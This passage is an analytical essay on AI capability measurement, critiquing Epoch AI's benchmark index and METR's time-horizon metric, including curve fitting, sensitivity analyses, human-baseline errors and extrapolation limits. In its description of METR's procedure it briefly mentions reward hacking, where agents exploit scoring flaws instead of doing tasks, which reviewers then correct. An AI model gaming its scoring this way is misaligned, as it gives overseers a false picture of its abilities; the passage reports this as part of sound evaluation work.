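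The objection weakens the factor of two more than the finding that progress sped up. The doubling in the table would disappear only if a point near 161 were worth about a quarter of a point near 140, which means points would have to lose half their value every ten points. If they lost half their value every twenty points, the second year would still show 1.4 times as much progress as the first. A critic who thinks progress didn't speed up at all therefore needs a reason to discount the top of the scale at the steeper rate.

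### Several abilities in one number

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that one number can describe a model, though it acknowledges that this is not true. Its prediction errors show a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Two models with the same index score can therefore suit quite different work.

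The assumption fails more badly when people are added to the scale. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy and score near chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single ranking of difficulty fits both groups. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks because including them made average people look far more capable in technical subjects than they are.

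In 2026 researchers refitted the data with four abilities for each test-taker, and included groups of people ranging from average adults to committees of experts. They named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

- On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models were above every human group, although the researchers thought that these tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do science.
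- On abstract puzzles, the best models were probably above average people but still below experts.
- On long tasks for agents, they had roughly reached the level of a skilled generalist by the end of August 2026.
- On older question-answering tests, nobody had measured the newest models, so the comparison with people was not informative.

The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a single-ability version, which is good evidence that the benchmarks measure more than one thing. The evidence for these particular four abilities is weaker. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions about how human groups rank and how models improve between releases. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

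Epoch AI addresses this by publishing separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a general score of 160. If its actual general score is 155, it is better at mathematics than is usual for its overall level.

A single number loses less information when it tracks a trend over several years, because most abilities have improved together. But a jump in one area may look like a general advance. If a developer concentrates on programming and most new benchmarks involve programming, its models' overall scores will rise quickly even if the models improve little at anything else.

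### Tests and models that shape each other

The choice of benchmarks depends partly on what current models can do. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Most of the index's information comes from tasks that current models can partly do, since skills that every model has, or that no model has begun to acquire, add little. Designers also often build new tests around what models have recently learned.

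This could produce an apparent acceleration. If test designers turned to mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers in 2024, just as developers began training reasoning models on them, the new tests would favour the new models and several measures would accelerate together. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the 2024 acceleration in both the index and the time horizon may come from a shared flaw like this, in which case the two measures don't confirm each other. Epoch AI's third accelerating measure was built from mathematics tests, so it may have the same flaw. A better check would be a fixed set of tasks, chosen before 2024 from areas that developers had not targeted, and hard enough to separate both older and newer models.

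Developers also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which raises scores more than ability on other work. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far these models trail the best proprietary ones. Companies can also choose which results to report. Epoch AI limits the effect of this by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are favorable or not.

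Those safeguards are weaker for Anthropic's internal index. Private benchmarks are less likely to leak into training data, but Anthropic's researchers see the scores while they develop new models and may favour changes that raise them. One outside analyst suggested that this could inflate the company's internal scores, whereas METR considered the possibility that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. An outside group could help settle the question by testing Anthropic's successive models, including the unreleased ones, on tasks the company had never seen.

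## The length of task an agent can complete

METR reports an agent's capability in terms of the time a person would need to do the same work, a more familiar unit than points on Epoch AI's index. If an agent's 50% time horizon is two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). By early 2026 METR was using 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are short, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the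 procedure:

1. Professionals do each task against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task's length is $\sqrt{1\times 4}$, or 2 hours.
2. An agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, in a scaffold that METR has tuned on a separate set of tasks. A program scores each attempt.
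3. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and correct the results.
4. METR fits a logistic curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of human time.

The curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

where $t$ is the task's length in human time. The fit chooses $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each agent. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Item response theory uses the same kind of curve but infers difficulty from test scores, whereas METR uses human time in its place.

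Some tasks are variations on one another, so METR groups the tasks into about 80 families and gives each task in a family of $n$ tasks a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Solving the equation for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$p\text{-horizon} = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in early 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. For $p = 0.8$ the bracket equals one quarter, so

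$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(720/70)} \approx 0.59$$

With this slope, doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The same two numbers determine the horizon at every other success rate.

| Success rate | Horizon implied for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 120 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

The top and bottom rows are not usable measurements. METR has no tasks close to 120 hours long. Kwa estimated in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring a real 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks limited every agent to a 98% success rate, every agent's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

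The middle rows matter to anyone who wants to delegate work. Kwa points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to notice. The headline figure of 12 hours is almost irrelevant for such tasks.

### What a twelve-hour horizon does not mean

Claude Opus 4.6 spends less than twelve hours on a task that takes a person twelve hours. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long an agent can run unattended.

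An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length often succeeds every time on some of them and fails every time on others. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The pattern holds widely. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that when an agent repeated one of METR's tasks, all its attempts had the same result 83% of the time. If the attempts had been independent draws from the fitted curve, the figure would have been about 60%. Rerunning an agent on a task it has failed is therefore unlikely to help much.

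METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a person new to the project. Its tasks contain all the information needed to do them, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who has worked on the same code for years might need much less time, and would also know things that nobody had written down.

METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows about the earlier ones.

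Finally, the horizon depends on the kind of work. In a follow-up study, METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. For some work, human time may not predict success at all. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of the programming jobs in its SWE-Lancer benchmark and a model's success rate, although more expensive jobs should generally take engineers longer. Kwa wrote that the reason was still unclear.

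### From minutes to a working week

The original paper found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a later version, OpenAI's o3 was among the best models, with a horizon of around 110 minutes. The researchers calculated that if the trend continued and applied to real software work, AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

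In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The next table gives the doubling times on both sets and, in the last column, the equivalent growth per year.

| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
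| Since 2023 | Enlarged | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth was faster in the later periods on both sets of tasks, but changing the tasks also changed the measured growth rate, even though the models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks that the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and that it had no strict rule for deciding which tasks belonged in the set.

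Models soon outgrew the enlarged task set too. In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, somewhat above the long-run trend. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative. The upper end of the interval can be very high when an agent solves most of the longest tasks, because there are few failures to show where its limit lies.

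In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Six months later, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that were more open-ended and tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

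A doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year. That is slower than the 17-fold growth METR calculated in January for the period since 2024, but the tasks had changed again, so the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown. Both figures show exponential growth continuing well past the task lengths that METR could measure in May.

The models did worse at tasks that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links the weakness to reinforcement learning, which has worked well for programming and mathematics because a program can check the answers, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims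 about rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

These results limit how a time horizon of one working week can be interpreted. An agent might complete a week's programming to a clear specification but be unable to decide what purpose the software should serve. People do both kinds of work in the same week, and a time horizon for specified programming cannot be averaged with a failure to decide what the software is for.

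### How the analysis moves the estimate

In a March 2026 sensitivity analysis, METR recalculated its results under other reasonable assumptions. The changes mattered most for Claude Opus 4.6, whose limit was then closest to the length of the longest available tasks.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| No task rated above 8 hours | about 10½ h |
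| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

Every alternative in the table gives a shorter horizon. All of these estimates fall within the published confidence interval, though the last is barely inside it. METR still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of method.

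Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve fits these failures poorly. If the curve gives an agent a 99.9% chance on a one-minute task and the agent fails, the penalty in the fit is ten times as large as for a failure at 50%. The fitted curve is therefore shallower, which reduces such penalties but also raises the predicted success rate on long tasks and lengthens the 50% horizon. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon rose from 70 minutes to more than two hours.

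A better agent can therefore get a worse headline score. The 80% figure is also less independent than it looks, because only two parameters describe the whole curve. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but there are too few tasks to fit many more parameters. Using one slope for all models predicted results on held-out task families better than METR's standard method did, so its estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes is at least as credible as the official 12 hours.

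The fall on private tasks came almost entirely from excluding RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the model is just good at this type of problem. If so, the scores are valid, but a handful of tasks still accounts for almost five hours of the horizon.

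Developers could exploit such a small sample. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 essay, points out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that largely decided the results for that year's leading models. The topics were public, so a developer could have trained for them specifically. The essay doesn't establish that any developer did.

### Equal steps in time, unequal steps in difficulty

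In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, and fitted its shape to the data. They used the same spline for every system, so they had far fewer quantities to estimate than if each system had its own.

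Task difficulty for agents rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, average difficulty hardly rose, so a small improvement in ability could raise an agent's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

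Their method predicted results on left-out task families better than the straight line did on all twelve measures they tried. Much of the advantage came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest systems, the two methods give nearly the same results. The finding therefore changes the estimates for earlier systems more than those for the latest ones, and makes part of the early growth look less impressive.

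Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the horizons from their own spline did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability at these tasks even where its times are wrong. But for tasks longer than about a day, difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time. If it levels off again somewhere between a day and a month, a modest improvement in ability will make horizons rise sharply.

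People also read the curve as a description of how agents fail while they work. Suppose an agent ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 80% horizon would be

$$12 \times \log_2\frac{1}{0.8} \approx 3.9\ \text{hours}$$

Claude Opus 4.6 managed only 70 minutes, possibly because the risk of failure is highest early in a task. A mix of tasks that an agent always passes and tasks that it always fails would also produce a shallow curve, even if the risk were no higher early in any single task.

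*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that METR's curve compares success at the end of short tasks with success at the end of other, longer ones. Inferring the risk at each point within a task requires assuming that an agent gets through the first two hours of a ten-hour task as often as it completes a two-hour task. This assumption failed in a controlled experiment. The experiment used two open models and one family of tasks, none of which required an agent, and it measured length in steps, so it can't be used to calculate the size of the error in METR's data. However, it does show that it is unsafe to estimate when agents go wrong within a task from their time horizons alone.

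### Errors in the human times

METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks, so it relied on an expert's estimate for each. Human times were scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring new models. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

Both timed attempts and estimates are rough measures of a task's length. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Some ratings are plainly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of one of the contributor's tasks at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

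Such errors don't cancel out at the top of the range. The set has few tasks that really take 20 hours or more, so a task rated at 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task that was overestimated than a longer one that was underestimated. As a result, agents get credit for longer tasks than they completed. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This produced the corrected figure of 7 hours 38 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The method is very uncertain because no one has data with less noise than the original.

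Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect, because it lowers the estimated length of tasks. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, while three others give up after eight. METR would rate the task at about 2.4 hours, the geometric mean of the two successes. Treating each failure as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours would raise that estimate, and with it the time horizons of agents that can do the task. Kwa defends leaving the failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Using an arithmetic mean instead of a geometric one would also make METR's task estimates about 25% longer.

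People are less likely to finish a long task than a short one, so holding agents to a 50% success rate at every length becomes more demanding, relative to people, as tasks get longer. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's chart probably understates how quickly agents are approaching human performance for this reason, and proposes comparing their success rate with people's at each length. It concedes that the resulting horizons, including the title's figure of more than 800,000 years, are very sensitive to the human baseline and that METR needs better baselines. The objection is sound, but the proposed alternative depends even more on the human data than METR's method does.

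### What the trend can support

The great advantage of measuring tasks by the time they take humans is the range it covers, which in METR's tasks runs from seconds to more than a day. Over such a wide range, an error that would ruin a comparison of two models may hardly affect a trend over many years. If GPT-2's horizon was three seconds in 2019 and Claude Opus 4.6's was 12 hours seven years later, the horizon doubled almost 14 times, or once every 6.1 months. If Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was actually 6 hours, the doubling time was 6.6 months.

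Over a short period, the same error makes the estimated growth rate very unreliable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Growth from 5 to 12 hours implies a doubling every two months, while growth from 5 to 6 hours implies one every nine and a half. The chart is good evidence that horizons have grown exponentially for years, but it doesn't reliably show whether any one model was ahead of schedule. A consistent bias in the longest tasks could also distort estimates of recent growth. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that, because most of those tasks lack measured human completion times, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

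*How to game the METR plot* argues more broadly that fitting logistic curves and adding only models likely to advance the frontier produces a steady exponential trend almost automatically. This goes too far because, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, release dates are not used to fit the horizons, so the line would go flat if new models stopped solving longer tasks. Selecting frontier models does, however, make the trend look smoother than progress across the whole field.

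Projecting the line forward is much less certain. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable models of growth to METR's data from the enlarged set. They fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also thinks METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten, whereas METR's own alternative curves changed them by a factor of two at most. To show how much the choice of curve can matter, Kwa cites a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines. Changing one assumption in that forecast, about how quickly the doublings speed up, moves the predicted arrival of AI that can automate coding between 2028 and 2050.

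METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, at different absolute lengths, which makes it unlikely that the growth is peculiar to its choice of tasks. Nathan Witkin, a critic of METR's chart, replied in the AI publication Transformer that many of the other benchmarks have the same faults, including guessed human times, unrealistic tasks and developers who train hard for them. He is right that the results are therefore not independent confirmation of the trend.

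Automatic scoring remains the hardest weakness to fix. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people, rather than a program, judged the work as a whole. Similarly, maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed their tests. Any task a program can score can also be used to train models. Kwa reasons that METR would have to make more realistic tasks than the laboratories do to build a test that doesn't overstate the models' abilities, which is difficult for a small organisation.

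Data from inside companies suggest that the difference can be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% reliability with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. The horizons based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the chart-based horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index rather than taking them from METR's measurements, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. METR's choice of curve probably does not explain the gap, because the alternatives it tried mostly lengthened the 80% horizon and would have widened the gap.

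The difference in the work is a more plausible cause. Research inside a company involves colleagues, unclear goals and knowledge of earlier projects, all of which METR's tasks leave out. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, and a factor of 33 is well within that range. Naam's comparison is therefore a reason not to use the chart to forecast how much of a researcher's job an agent can take over, but it doesn't contradict the measurements on METR's own tasks.

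Doubling an agent's horizon doesn't double the amount of work its users can delegate. Kwa notes that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix. To measure how much faster people work with an agent, researchers would have to record the time those people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and finishing the work by hand.
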